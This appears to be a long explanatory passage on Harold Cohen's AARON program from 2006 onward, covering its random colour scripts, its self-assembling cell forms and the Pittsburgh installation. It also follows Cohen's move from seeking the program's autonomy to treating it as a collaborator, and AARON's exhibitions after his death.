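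Even with the lines removed, Cohen believed that viewers would stop paying attention to a shape's colour once they recognised it as a picture of something. He therefore wanted shapes that evoked leaves or flowers without representing any particular kind. He considered the French painter Pierre Bonnard one of the few people who had managed to organise recognisable scenes around colour. Cohen knew of no colour theory that supported or contradicted his belief about viewers, which is best read as an account of what he wanted from his own pictures.

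### The rules become too tangled to extend

Cohen kept adding rules as he found more details for AARON to deal with. The rules worked well, but each new one had to fit with all the existing ones. The Computer Arts Society's *Harold Cohen AARON, Colorist* (2012) preserves the abstract of a talk he gave in November 2006. By then, changing or adding a rule often broke code elsewhere, deep in the program.

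Suppose, in the earlier example, that Cohen adds a plant beside the woman's face, and AARON makes the leaves so dark that they merge with the dark blue wall. He writes a rule that lightens leaves against dark backgrounds. The leaves now stand out from the wall, but they are as light as the face, so the edge between leaves and face becomes weak. He can add an exception for leaves that touch faces, but it may interfere with a rule about sweaters. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that could interfere with each other, and two hundred make 19,900.

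The way AARON specified colours made the work harder. Its rules produced three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and a colour's brightness depends on all three in unequal proportions. On a standard screen, green at its maximum value measures about ten times as bright as blue at its maximum. Cohen had built the system around brightness, but his rules could control it only indirectly.

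The 2006 abstract describes the rule base as highly successful, and AARON could have gone on colouring pictures with it indefinitely. But Cohen could no longer improve the rules without damaging them, and the program could not untangle them for him. He started rewriting them to specify hue, lightness and saturation directly. Before he had finished, he abandoned the whole system for a method that took only a few lines of code.

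## The random colour script and self-assembling forms, 2006–2009

Cohen woke one morning in 2006 with a complete plan for the method that replaced AARON's colouring rules. It was so simple-minded that he thought he must have dreamed it, but he tried it because it would take so little effort. He programmed it in about half an hour, though Franz says it took twenty minutes, after breakfast. Three years later, in a talk at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Cohen called it the best idea he had had in forty years of programming.

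The old colour rules had dealt with particular situations, such as a sweater next to a background of similar brightness, whereas the new method chose lightness and saturation at random, using weighted probabilities. In 2009 Cohen found an equally simple way for AARON to make shapes, and its success made him wonder what he had long meant by autonomy.

### Nine numbers and a script

AARON now specified a colour by its hue, its lightness and its saturation. Cohen described the procedure for lightness and saturation in three steps:

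1. AARON picks three random numbers in a high range, three in a middle range and three in a low range. These nine numbers are the only values it can use for lightness or saturation anywhere in the picture. (The original version had seven numbers in each range.)
2. It makes a script out of two-letter codes. The first letter gives the range for lightness and the second gives the range for saturation, so HL means high lightness and low saturation. Nine codes are possible.
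3. It assigns each code a percentage, which determines how often it uses that code when it needs a new colour.

In Cohen's example, AARON uses HM 70% of the time, ML 20% and HH 10%. He did not give the nine numbers, so this illustration uses invented ones on a scale from 0 to 100: 78, 85 and 93 for high, 44, 52 and 61 for middle, and 9, 17 and 28 for low. To colour the leaves of a tree, all in the same green hue, AARON draws a random number from 1 to 100 for each leaf. A number up to 70 selects HM, 71 to 90 selects ML, and anything higher selects HH. AARON then picks one of the three values in each range.

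| Leaf | Random number | Code | Lightness | Saturation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | HM | 85 | 52 | Pale green |
| 2 | 81 | ML | 52 | 17 | Greyish green |
| 3 | 8 | HM | 78 | 44 | Soft light green |
| 4 | 96 | HH | 78 | 93 | Bright light green |
| 5 | 57 | HM | 93 | 61 | Almost white |

Nobody can predict the colour of the next leaf, but the overall balance is fairly stable. In a tree with 200 leaves, about 140 will be light and moderately saturated, about 40 greyish and of medium lightness, and about 20 light and highly saturated. None will be dark, because the script contains no code that begins with L.

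AARON chose hues separately. In the earliest versions it assigned them by family, so all the leaves on a tree had the same hue and differed only in lightness and saturation. Cohen gave a talk at the University of Sussex, in 2006 according to his *Bibliography*, and the university's notes on it also describe random colour schemes in which an object's class determined its base colour. By 2009 AARON was choosing hues more by how they related to the background and to one another. Cohen did not explain how it did this, so the nine numbers and the script do not fully account for the colouring method.

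As Cohen described it, the method never compared the lightness of neighbouring shapes, although AARON's first colouring rules had been based on controlling those differences. With the example script, two leaves have about a 23% chance of having exactly the same lightness, and two leaves on the same tree have about a 6% chance of having exactly the same colour. Two leaves that merge do little harm in a mass of foliage, but a face that merged with the wall behind it would spoil a portrait. The method may therefore have succeeded partly because AARON had stopped drawing people by then and, according to the Sussex notes, was drawing close-ups of foliage.

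### Scripts that Cohen could not read

Cohen could see no reason why random numbers and percentages should produce usable colour schemes except by accident, but most of the schemes were usable. From the first morning, he saw colour relationships he had never used as a painter and would never have tried for. One script produced delicate, silvery greys. Another produced a picture that was almost completely black.

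But few of these schemes suited his own art, so he stopped having AARON generate a new script for each picture and settled on a handful that consistently gave him vivid, interesting results. These were a tiny fraction of the possible scripts, since the nine codes allow 43,758 even if the percentages come only in steps of ten, as in his example. The nine numbers still changed from picture to picture, but AARON now used them with scripts that Cohen, an expert colourist, had picked by eye.

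Cohen could recognise a good script only by running it. In three years he never managed to predict a script's results by reading it, the way a musician might hear a tune by reading the score. He could not write a script to get an effect he wanted, and he could adjust an existing one only in the most general way. The Computer Arts Society abstract from November 2006 describes the program as having "a high level of control over the 'kind' of coloring it does". Both can be true because a script that Cohen had chosen could reliably produce one kind of colouring even though he could not have designed that script.

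Some of the difficulty probably comes from how the numbers interact. In the usual formula for hue, lightness and saturation, a very light colour looks pale whatever its saturation. If leaf 4 had a lightness of 93 instead of 78, it would be almost white, and the gap between its green and red light would be smaller than in the greyish leaf 2. Hue matters too, because a pure yellow looks far brighter than a pure blue although the formula gives them the same lightness. Someone reading a script has to imagine these effects for hundreds of shapes at once, and Cohen had already concluded that people are very bad at imagining complex colour schemes.

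He also found the method alien because he could not have coloured a picture that way himself. At the Orcas Center in 2010 he said that he could not even describe it without looking back at the code. After years of making the program do things his way, he said, it was almost as if it had asked him to say what he wanted and leave the rest to it. He admitted that this was fanciful. The idea had come to him in his sleep, not from the program.

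### A hundred pictures by morning

By 2007 Cohen could start AARON before he went to bed and find a hundred original pictures the next day. In *Forty-Five Years Later…*, a catalogue essay from May of that year, he judged them all good and some "much better than good". He thought the colour was more exciting and effective than anything he had managed himself.

The essay is about what computers can't do. People often told Cohen that computers can do only what someone tells them to do. He accepted this for the sake of argument, but replied that the real question was how much a person could tell them. He doubted that anyone had found the limit. Over forty years he had seen one supposedly impossible task after another become possible, and he kept a "can't-do-that" list for AARON. Colouring had been on the list for years before he removed it.

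He dated that change to about the time an IBM computer beat the world chess champion, which he said had made him think about how differently people and machines might do the same job. But the chess victory cannot have caused the breakthrough, because IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AARON was colouring pictures on the screen by the end of 1992. In the Orcas Center talk, Cohen placed both events in the mid-1980s. The comparison with chess may have helped him explain the breakthrough afterwards.

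Two items were still on the list in 2007: AARON could not select which of the hundred pictures Cohen should print, and it could not work out the implications of what it already did well and "move on to new definitions, new art". Cohen doubted that either was an absolute limit on what computers could do, although he knew he might never find a solution.

AARON had a complete record of how it had made each picture, but this was not much help with the first item. Cohen explained why in his October 2006 paper *AARON, Colorist: from Expert System to Expert*, in a passage his son quotes in Right Click Save. AARON could record the values of all the many variables that its performance depended on, but they did not amount to a useful description of the picture. "I have access to the images; AARON has access only to the numbers", Cohen wrote. Two pictures made with the same script and the same nine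 numbers could differ greatly in quality because of where the colours happened to fall. To choose between them, AARON would need a description of what Cohen saw when he looked at them, and he was not sure that he could devise one.

This was the same lack of judgement he had reported in 1979, but better output had made it more of a nuisance. If most of the hundred pictures had been bad, a crude test for rejecting failures would have saved him a lot of work. Since he considered them all good, he had to make finer distinctions, which are harder to put into a rule.

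The essay also shows how Cohen's aim had shifted. He had started out wanting rules that would let a painting "paint itself", and at first he used a computer only to execute them. His work on colour led him to see the rules as the program itself, and he became more interested in how much the program could do alone. In 2007 he decided that his joke from the late 1970s about having a posthumous exhibition of new work had been a manifesto all along. In the abstract of *Art in Consumerland; Where, Exactly?*, Cohen (2008) called AARON "a largely autonomous art-making computer program" and a "world-class colorist".

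### A million pictures in Pittsburgh

In 2009 the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh gave AARON a chance to work without Cohen for much longer than a night, as part of a new permanent robotics exhibition, roboworld. *Robots R Us* (Frazier, 2009) dates the exhibition's opening to 13 June. According to an interview in Carnegie Museums' *Face Time* (2009), AARON was there to make visitors ask whether a program can be creative and whether a robot can be an artist.

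Cohen delivered the program at the end of May. It was meant to run continuously on a huge monitor for ten years. AARON kept adding new material in the foreground and from time to time deleted the oldest material from the background, so there were no separate pictures with a beginning and an end. The new shapes covered much of what remained, and each cycle of about five minutes left a substantially different image on the screen. At that rate AARON would make 288 images a day and about 1.05 million in ten years, and nobody was storing them.

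Cohen did not believe AARON was the most creative system in history, though he said in July that he would have to call it that if volume were the measure of creativity. He had rejected that measure in 1976. He thought the installation made it harder to give him all the credit. When he hung a dozen of AARON's images in a gallery, most viewers decided the creativity was his. He pointed out that he would not be in Pittsburgh to instruct the program, just as he was usually asleep when it worked in his studio.

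In the studio, though, Cohen chose which of the night's pictures to print, so gallery visitors saw only his selection. Visitors in Pittsburgh would see whatever the program produced. The installation therefore demonstrates AARON's reliability better than any gallery show, but it is weaker evidence of independence from Cohen, since he had written the code that grew the shapes.

### Cells, tendrils and plants

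Cohen had become tired of that code. He had to write a separate procedure for each family of plants. When AARON's setting changed from forest and meadow to something more like an underwater reef, he had to write new procedures for every family he wanted to add. In the Orcas Center talk he complained of a "simple-minded accumulation" of separate chunks of code. He could also recognise the same few procedures in picture after picture, though he suspected that nobody else could.

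As soon as he had delivered the Pittsburgh version, he started on a new one and asked why AARON couldn't generate its own forms. The conventional approach would have been to work out what makes a set of marks suggest a plant and then to encode that theory. Cohen avoided this after waking up with a single term in his head, "self-assembly", which he thought he might have read in *New Scientist* the night before. (In 2010 he said that his experience with the colour method had never been repeated. He may have meant that only the colour method arrived as a complete procedure.)

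Self-assembly gave Cohen the idea of a simple unit that joins others by following its own local rules. He chose a triangular cell, the simplest shape that would fill space. A new cell attaches by its narrow end, and other cells can then attach to its two remaining corners and to the point midway between them.

AARON turns these cells into a drawing as follows:

1. It attaches cells one after another until it has the required number. In Cohen's first sketch, the only rule was that the point of attachment had to fall within the body of an existing cell.
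2. It traces the outer boundary of the resulting mass and makes a polygon from the attachment points that lie on it.
3. It draws the polygon with essentially the same freehand line method that Cohen had developed for the first AARON.

The mass of cells gives the program something to draw around, much as a core figure did in the 1980s. Cohen had programmed into AARON what made up a person's skeleton, but nothing in the new program described the finished mass.

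Even the first rule produced a wide variety of abstract shapes. Cohen also wanted some that looked almost like things, and he got them by making the rules more specialised. When each cell could attach only to the one before it, the cells formed a meandering tendril. Attaching at the left or right corner turned the tendril to that side. He then changed the rule so that a cell occasionally attached to an earlier cell and growth continued from there, which produced a distinctly plantlike form.

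Suppose, for illustration, that the altered rule sends every third cell back, starting with the fifth:

| New cell | Attaches to (tendril) | Attaches to (plant) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |

The tendril is a single chain that ends at cell 8. The plant has a stem that ends at cell 4, a side branch that starts at cell 2 and ends at cell 7, and another branch that has just started at cell 3. It looks like a plant because it branches, but the program has no rule about stems or branches as such. Cohen turned the slender plants into something like cactuses by making the cells wider relative to their length.

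The cells assembled into simple elements, and these into more complex ones. The finished elements then gathered into colonies, with each new element going to an area that already had several of its own kind. When a colony could support no more, the next element went to the least populated part of the picture and started a new colony. Cohen had not intended this as a method of composition, but he thought the resulting compositions were as good as anything AARON had produced before.

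### "Absolutely autonomous"

Cohen had rewritten much of the program in about a month, and the result bothered him. He had always treated autonomy as a matter of degree, and to let AARON make more of the decisions in a picture, he had given it more knowledge, more intelligence or both. The new version had no knowledge base that he could identify. It followed local rules without a plan and, he said, did not have to make a single decision about how to proceed. Cohen concluded that it was "absolutely autonomous" because it was more like a natural system than an intelligent one.

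Cohen saw at once that this was not what he had meant by autonomy. If autonomy is responsibility for decisions, a program with absolute autonomy would be responsible for all of them. Cohen thought such a program would need all the relevant knowledge and intelligence, as well as a purpose. The new AARON apparently had none of these. He admitted that after half a lifetime trying to make the program intelligent, he was "deeply troubled by the sudden apparent irrelevance of intelligence".

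The word "absolutely" makes the puzzle look deeper than it is, because it suggests that the new AARON had reached the top of the scale on which Cohen had measured the earlier versions. But a program can run without a person and still be responsible for few decisions. AARON was already completing drawings without any input in 1979.

By Cohen's usual measure, the new version was somewhat more autonomous. It could produce many different forms from a few rules, so he no longer needed a separate procedure for each family of forms. But he still wrote the attachment rules and kept the ones whose results he liked. AARON did not discover that sending a cell back along the chain produces a plant-like form, and it could not have recognized the resemblance.

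Cohen also exaggerated how little the program decided. An element has to join a colony of its own kind, or go elsewhere if the colony is full. This is an if-then rule much like those of the 1970s, and AARON had to test the state of the picture to apply it. Finding the least populated area requires information about the whole picture, so it isn't a local operation. The description of a natural system running on local rules fits the growth of a tendril much better than it fits the composition.

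The unexpected result was close to what Cohen had wanted at the start. In the 2007 essay, he recalled making his 1966 Venice Biennale paintings by spattering paint on the canvas to create a kind of terrain, then applying rules for how a line would move through it. He had compared those rules to gravity, which controls how water flows over rough ground. A painting that "paints itself" this way needs no knowledge or intelligence. Cohen started to care about a program's intelligence later, and he traced his assumptions about what a program should be to his time among the builders of expert systems at Stanford.

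### Knowledge in a few lines of code

Cohen used those assumptions to explain the puzzle. Expert systems had taught him to expect an expert's knowledge to appear in a program as recognisable rules, so when he saw no such rules he concluded that there was no knowledge. But he thought the programmers of expert systems, who were rarely the experts themselves, were unlikely to think of putting a specialist's knowledge into a short procedure that was nothing like the specialist's own methods. Cohen knew both colour and programming, and had worked on AARON almost every day for more than thirty years.

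Cohen applied this argument mainly to the colour script, which had three years of results behind it, while the form generator was only five or six weeks old. The script let AARON perform as an accomplished colourist, and Cohen considered three explanations: this level of performance could happen by accident, he had stumbled on a very unlikely strategy that happened to work, or the procedure was "profoundly" based on knowledge. He favoured the last but admitted that he could not explain how half a lifetime's experience had turned into a few lines of code in half an hour.

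Some of Cohen's knowledge is easy to find in the script. He knew that lightness matters more than hue, and the script controls lightness directly. It also limits each picture to nine values, so the same degrees of lightness and saturation recur, which probably helps to hold the colours together. The uneven percentages let one kind of colour dominate while others appear as accents. A beginner might have allowed every value and used them all equally often.

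However, the argument shows at most that Cohen needed his experience to invent the method, which may still contain little of that experience. He also left out a fourth possibility, that he hit upon a procedure that generates many plausible colour schemes and then used his trained eye to pick the best. This fits his own account well, because he could not design a good script but could recognise one, and he kept only a handful. Much of the expertise in AARON's colouring after 2006 may therefore have come from him selecting scripts after the program was running.

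Cohen could have tested this by changing the procedure, for example by giving all nine codes equal percentages or allowing any value for lightness, and asking painters to compare the pictures without knowing which was which. If the altered versions had done as well, the script's design would have mattered less than he thought. He reported no such comparison, but he did reduce the numbers in each range from seven to three and considered the difference superficial, which suggests that at least this detail was not critical.

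The same analysis applies to the form generator. Its rules contain no facts about plants, but Cohen wanted shapes on the edge of being recognisable, and he adjusted the rules until he saw some. His knowledge of what looks like a plant influenced which rules he kept, while AARON ran the rules without that knowledge.

### Creativity between program and programmer

Cohen then considered who deserved the credit. "Computational creativity", the subject of the Dagstuhl seminar, could mean the creativity of programs, human creativity that uses computers as a medium, or some combination of human and machine in which the developing creativity of one is reflected in the better performance of the other. Cohen thought his history committed him to the combination, though he had always described his goal as autonomy. He would not have known how to make a program creative, but he could always look for another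 decision to hand over to it.

Cohen was willing to call AARON creative in colour and form, since he could not entirely dismiss a million original images. But he considered this secondary to the creativity in the relationship between program and programmer, because he thought only a dialogue between them could turn a human purpose into something a machine could carry out. Without that dialogue, he thought, people could only define the machine as an imitation human being.

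The colour script is the best example of what Cohen meant. He developed a method that no painter could have used by hand and AARON could not have invented, after decades of seeing what the program did with his instructions and changing them in response. Dividing the credit equally between him and AARON would miss how much each stage of the work depended on the one before.

Still, "dialogue" overstates an exchange in which only Cohen could object, explain or change his mind. He compared his intimacy with the program to his intimacy with paint, and painters also discover what they want by seeing what their materials do. Unlike paint, AARON can produce a hundred finished pictures while the artist is asleep. This is a good reason to treat it as more than a material, but not as a partner in deciding what to try next.

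The theory also explains the program's history better than it explains individual pictures. It explains how AARON came to have its colour script, but much less about a picture made in Pittsburgh in the seventh year, long after Cohen had stopped giving that version instructions. That picture is better described by saying that Cohen wrote the procedures and selected the scripts, and that AARON determined the particular shapes, colours and positions.

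Cohen predicted that computers would become enormously more powerful, but that this alone would not make them creative on their own. If they ever became so, he expected it to happen slowly, through gains accumulated from dialogues like his with AARON, and they would still need the expertise that human creativity had always required. He based this prediction on a single partnership, in which his two biggest advances had arrived overnight in forms he could not explain.

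The new version of AARON also put Cohen's partnership with the program in doubt. He had nothing to contribute to its colours, and now he seemed unnecessary to its drawing too, which soon led to a personal crisis. He told the Dagstuhl audience that his task was "to find a way back into the dialog" and that he had no idea how to do it.

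## From autonomy to collaboration, 2010–2016

Before he sought a way back into the dialogue with AARON, Cohen had wanted the program to work without him. On 23 February 2005 he wrote to the psychologist Louise Sundararajan, "Why do I want AARON to be autonomous? To be god," and added that he wanted to leave behind something that had never existed before. She published the email in *Harold Cohen and AARON: Collaborations in the Last Six Years* (Sundararajan, 2021). Twelve days earlier he had reminded her of his joke about a posthumous exhibition of new work. But on the same day he wrote that he could change the rules and AARON could not, because "It IS the rules". He thought this made AARON the most remarkable artist's assistant in history, but not an artist.

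Sundararajan takes the first email to mean that AARON was to be godlike, but the grammar suggests that Cohen meant himself, as the maker of something that would carry on without him. If so, the emails are consistent, because a posthumous exhibition needs a program that can make pictures by itself but doesn't need one that can change its own rules.

### The end of the dialogue

Four years later Cohen had nearly got what he wanted, and it made him miserable. The self-assembling version of 2009 could generate its own shapes, and AARON was already colouring and composing without help. In his 2010 Orcas Center talk, *Driving the Creative Machine*, he described his biggest personal crisis in many years, when he felt that his dialogue with the program had been "abruptly terminated". A year later he compared it to facing a divorce, in an interview with the artist Sheldon Brown for the exhibition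 catalogue *Collaborations with My Other Self* (Sundararajan and Brown, 2011).

Cohen still had problems to work on. AARON could not assess its own pictures, and he said in the talk that he might have tackled this. He gave as his reason for not doing so that you can't change the subject in the middle of a dialogue. This is odd, since he had changed the subject several times before, most obviously when he moved from drawing to colour.

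The way the new version made shapes suggests a better reason. Cohen got usable results only when he wrote rules for attaching cells without thinking about how the result would look. When he aimed for something in particular, such as an octopus or a fish, the results were hopeless. He could only choose whether to use a shape or abandon it, and teaching AARON to judge its own pictures would have taken even that choice away from him.

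### One small panel

With exhibitions coming up, Cohen stopped programming and concentrated on printing AARON's pictures. Then somebody put him forward for a competition to design a hanging sculpture for a county administration complex in San Diego. He planned a piece fifteen feet high but did not get the commission. He was left with a large model and some small panels he had printed to show the judges how the sculpture would look from either end of the hall.

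One of these panels is the best-documented work of the period. Cohen had printed the image in colour on a neutral grey background that he disliked. One day, with nothing better to do, he got out his oil paints, which had been in storage for ten years, and painted over the grey, leaving the printed shapes alone. He could hardly believe how much the picture changed, and he told Brown that nobody could distinguish the painted parts from the printed ones any longer.

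Cohen tried a second panel, with the same result. Then he started on pictures he had already set aside for a London exhibition, painting over the backgrounds at first and later the entire images. By September 2010 he thought this might be the most important step he had taken since he encountered his first computer.

In late 2009, Cohen was simplifying AARON's pictures, and their large, flat areas of colour looked as if nobody had made them. He later argued that people had always made images by handling physical materials, which left traces in the result, whereas a printer gives every dot the same emphasis, so a print carries no sign of handling. Viewers look for an image's meaning only if they believe that someone meant it. Someone who sees an elephant in a cloud, for example, doesn't conclude that the cloud was meant to show one. AARON's earlier, crowded pictures had avoided the problem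 because, as with photographs, viewers found the intention in the subject.

In the 1970s Cohen had relied on the freehand line to make viewers believe that someone had made the marks on purpose, but he now thought this took real paint. The panel is poor evidence for the effect of paint, because he replaced grey with other colours at the same time as he replaced print with paint. A printed background in the same colours might have improved the picture just as much, and he does not mention trying one.

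### Who did what

Cohen soon changed the program to suit the new method. AARON now produced an underpainting instead of a finished picture, and Cohen printed this first layer on canvas and completed it in oils. In 2011 he had the program print only the outlines, with a separate colour sketch to guide him. He made the last three works in that year's exhibition at the University of California, San Diego, this way. Oil paint looks best when light reflects from a white ground underneath it, and he felt that he lost some clarity by painting over a printed layer.

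| Method | What AARON supplied | What Cohen did |
|---|---|---|
| Prints, until early 2010 | A complete picture in colour | Selected, printed and mounted it |
| Overpainting, 2010 | A complete picture in colour | Printed it, then painted over the background or the whole image |
| Underpainting, 2010–11 | A first layer for him to continue | Finished it in oils |
| Outlines, 2011 | A line drawing and a colour sketch | Painted in oils with the sketch as a guide |
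| Bare canvas, about 2012–14 | A line drawing | Coloured some areas and left the rest blank |
| Touch screen, 2015–16 | A line drawing | Coloured it on the screen and adjusted the print |

AARON's share of the decisions shrank over these years. The outline method closely resembled how Cohen had painted from AARON's screen images in 1993, but at that time he was planning a machine to take over the painting.

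Cohen did not add shapes of his own, partly because he found AARON's "handwriting" too hard to imitate, but he did alter passages that were difficult to read. For example, AARON separated overlapping shapes by putting a shadow on the one behind. Cohen left these shadows out, which meant adjusting the colours slightly. He told Sundararajan that he was clarifying what AARON "intended" (the quotation marks are Cohen's).

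Choosing pictures also became a different kind of work for Cohen. Sundararajan (2013), in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity*, quotes an email in which he explained that most of a complex program's pictures turn out roughly as the programmer expects, while a few at the extremes are surprising. He had often picked surprising ones that pointed in a direction he wanted to go, and he needed a large output to find them. By April 2013 he was looking for drawings he could turn into paintings but was still unsure what to look for. He wrote that selection was now "part of the creative process".

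By then Cohen was leaving much of the canvas bare. Sundararajan had told him about the void in classical Chinese painting, an empty area that does not represent sky or any other physical thing. Sundararajan (2019) publishes, in *Harold Cohen (1928-2016)*, an April 2013 email in which he called the new work "evidently strongly influenced" by her observations. AARON's lines ran across the unpainted canvas, and Cohen used patches of colour to show which lines belonged together. He compared this to naming constellations in a random scatter of stars.

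Sundararajan also connects the void with the three outline paintings of 2011. The evidence for this is weaker, because Cohen's explanation to Brown was about light reflecting from a white ground beneath the paint, which is a reason to drop the underpainting but not to leave canvas bare.

### Painting with a finger

In 2015, when Cohen was finding it hard to get around, he began colouring AARON's drawings on a seven-foot touch screen. He described the system in *Fingerpainting for the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2016). AARON made line drawings on one computer, and Cohen transferred the selected ones to a second, which ran the touch screen and a smaller monitor with the controls. He chose a brush size, mixed a colour with three sliders and painted with his finger. He could have twelve pictures in progress and move freely between them.

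The system stored each colour in a numbered "pot" and recorded the pot's number for every stroke, rather than the colour itself. If Cohen had made forty strokes with a dark blue from pot 5 and then changed the pot's contents to grey, all forty strokes would turn grey. He could also limit a change to one part of the picture. This led him to think more about how the colours related to one another.

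A third computer printed the finished picture on canvas. The printer could not reproduce some of the colours on the screen, so Cohen adjusted them by hand until the relationships between the colours worked. He did not mind if individual colours differed slightly from those on the screen, since nobody else would see it.

This method fits awkwardly with his explanation of the 2010 panel. He had gone back to oil paint because prints looked untouched by hand, and now his finished works were prints again. The strokes still recorded the movement of his finger, but nobody had handled any paint. Cohen wrote that he wanted to unload the skills that come with a physical medium and make simple, undecorated work. Real paint may have mattered to the panel, but he did not need it to collaborate with AARON.

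Cohen was most interested in the fact that he was now working inside the program. Previously he had to print a drawing before he could colour it. He thought the change might lead to "a new level of intimacy" with AARON, or to something he could not yet imagine. He called it the most radical work he had done, according to notes that Sundararajan took in January 2016 and Cohen later approved. He died on 27 April, less than three months after finishing the paper.

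### What Cohen meant by a collaborator

Cohen told Brown in 2011, "I no longer think very much about the program's autonomy." He said he had begun as AARON's teacher and then spent most of his time in computing trying to make it work without a human guide. He now thought of it as a collaborator rather than a talented assistant.

AARON came to be called a collaborator just as it was starting to make fewer decisions. The word describes Cohen better. In the Orcas Center talk he said that he was "becoming collaborator", because he was no longer only the rule-giver and was contributing something to the pictures that the program could not. He moved between the studio and the computer as part of one continuing dialogue. He liked to call himself a prototype cyborg whose brain implants were on his desk.

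Cohen's preference had clearly changed. In his 2007 essay, he had presented the posthumous exhibition as a manifesto. When Brown suggested in 2011 that AARON might outlive him, Cohen agreed that it could go on producing pictures indefinitely, but said "it would go on being the same work". He suspected that AARON would end when he did, because he could not see why anybody would want to take up his other half and thought people should build their own.

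But his view of AARON's abilities had hardly changed. By "the same work" he meant new images made to the same formulation, as one would expect from a program that, as he wrote in 2005, could not change its rules. He added that most human artists also stick to one formulation, though not for two hundred years. He had already proposed in July 2009, about a year before he picked up a brush, that creativity lay in the dialogue between program and programmer. The crisis came later and gave him a strong personal reason to act on this idea.

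In 2010 Cohen added to the theory, complaining that popular accounts of creativity deal only with its mechanisms, such as applying ideas from one field to another. They leave out the "engine", by which he meant the needs that drive a particular person, formed by a lifetime's experience of the world and of oneself. His own turn to computing, for example, had started with a worry that he would run out of invention. He did not expect a machine without a self to wonder, as an artist alone in a studio might, how to get back on the path to a vague but persistent goal.

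This gave Cohen a further reason for keeping a person in the process, although he based it on a few episodes from his own life. When asked whether he could still believe in machine creativity, he answered "Certainly!" and offered his dialogue with AARON as a small example. He had found that he did not enjoy working with a more autonomous AARON, but he had not shown that greater autonomy was out of reach.

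### AARON as an "other self"

The title *Collaborations with My Other Self* came out of a year of emails with Sundararajan. Drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, she argued that thinking is a conversation with oneself, and that the self must go through an "other" to return to itself. She suggested that AARON was Cohen's other. He had built it less to be productive than to have something to converse with, and it was useful because it was so unlike him. Cohen told Brown he thought she was right.

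Sundararajan helped Cohen reach this agreement, which weakens it as evidence. She sent him drafts based on theories he did not know and revised them until his comments became redundant. She describes her role as "catalytic". In the exhibition catalogue, Cohen thanked her for telling him something about his work that he hadn't known, which suggests he adopted the idea of the other self from her.

His fullest statement of the idea also came late. In October 2011, after a reviewer of her paper had asked about the program's name, he emailed her that he had been both Moses, the law-giver, and Aaron, the artist, and that the two had slowly learned to work as a single whole. He said in the same email that he had chosen the name to start an alphabetical series (Aaron, Bernard, Charles) and realised only six months later that it was his own Hebrew name.

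Cohen questioned some of what she sent him. When she cited the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that painters constantly look back and forth between the scene and the canvas, Cohen replied that he had timed his drawing students with a stopwatch. They looked at the model about every thirty seconds in the first five minutes, two or three times in the next five, and perhaps once or not at all in the five after that. He thought they were drawing what was in their heads. Part of the idea was also his own, since he had called AARON his "surrogate self" in 2007, during a five-year break in their correspondence.

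Sundararajan's account is strongest when explaining why success made Cohen unhappy. A program that could make a hundred good pictures overnight would have been a triumph if he had wanted only pictures, but it was a loss if he wanted something to respond to. His last emails to her support this reading. In February 2016 he compared AARON's drawings to dust scattered so thinly through space that it looks like a nebula only from light years away. He wrote that the program generated the clusters and "it's my job to find the horse's head". Visitors to his exhibitions in the 1970s had found the animals in AARON's drawings for themselves, whereas Cohen now used colour to do some of this for them.

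Sundararajan also argues that creativity belongs to the interpreting mind and not to computation, because what an image stands for is absent, and absence "can only be inferred, not computed". But programs routinely infer things that are absent from their input. In 1988, for example, AARON used the positions of a figure's joints to infer which parts of the body hid others. Her argument needs a kind of inference that no program could carry out, and she does not identify one. In her 2013 article, she also states that Cohen consistently rejected claims of machine creativity, which is hard to reconcile with the "Certainly!" of 2010.

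### AARON without Cohen

Soon after Cohen died, a thunderstorm cut the power to his studio. When the power came back, his assistant Tom Machnik could not get AARON's drawing program or the finger-painting program to run. Machnik told Sundararajan that in January 2018 only the computer that controlled the printing was fully working. A separate version of AARON from March 2007 still ran on Windows XP, so the studio could go on producing AARON pictures, but not with the version Cohen had been developing.

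The Whitney Museum's exhibition, from 3 February to 19 May 2024, also relied on older versions. *Harold Cohen's pioneering AI works provide essential context* (Yavuz, 2024) describes four live systems. *KCAT*, from 2001, and *Gijon*, from 2007, made pictures on large projections and soon discarded or painted over them. Two plotters drew on paper, one with *KCAT*'s figures and the other with the mazes of 1971–72. Each drawing received a Whitney stamp, and a technician signed and dated it and hung it on the wall. The museum expected thousands of drawings, and planned to keep a few and give most to the Cohen family trust.

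Getting the old code to work took a good deal of programming. According to Artnet News' *Artist Harold Cohen's Pioneering A.I. Art-Making Software Will Be Revisited*, there are about sixty versions of AARON. The code for the mazes was found in one of Cohen's notebooks, written in BASIC, and had to be recreated in Python. Paul Cohen, who rewrote the plotter code, said they had resurrected "a dinosaur from three different skeletons".

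This was restoration, though, because the aim was to recover what the program used to do. Development had meant changing the rules so that AARON would make different kinds of pictures. Even in Harold Cohen's lifetime, the program could run without further development, as the Pittsburgh version did while he reworked AARON in his studio.

Christiane Paul, who curated the exhibition, doubts that the plotters were producing real Cohens. In the Whitney Museum's audio guide she says that a real one requires Cohen, the AARON software and the process between them, so there is a good argument that AARON "effectively ended in 2016". McNeil concludes that Cohen "is producing new work posthumously after all". They mean different things by new work. The plotters made drawings that had not existed before, so the joke literally came true. But nobody was changing the formulation, so in the terms Cohen used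 in 2011 the drawings were the same work.

Yavuz quotes a 1972 brochure in which Cohen argued that whoever supplies the program is "in a real sense present" while the machine runs. Cohen was present at the Whitney in this sense, since the plotters followed his rules, but he could no longer revise those rules. Paul also told Yavuz that Cohen had not intended to set up a process that could run without him. This was true of Cohen in 2011, but in 2005 and 2007 he had hoped to create such a process.

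AARON has continued to appear in public. Gazelli Art House, which represents Cohen's estate, announced a solo booth of paintings, drawings and live-running code for *Art Basel* (2026), from 18 to 21 June. It promised visitors "a living studio collaborator operating in real time" instead of a historical artefact. The code can make pictures at an art fair as it did in the studio, but the collaboration also depended on Cohen.

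## Why Cohen thought self-modification needs a changeable worldview

AARON stopped developing when Cohen died, because nobody else was changing its rules in the way he had. A program that could change its own rules might not depend on a person in this way, a possibility Cohen had considered in a paper for an October 1999 conference on creativity and cognition at Loughborough, England. *A self-defining game for one player* (Cohen, 1999) argued that the ability to modify its own code was not what ultimately limited a program's creativity, and that the program would also have to change its reasons for having one rule rather than another.

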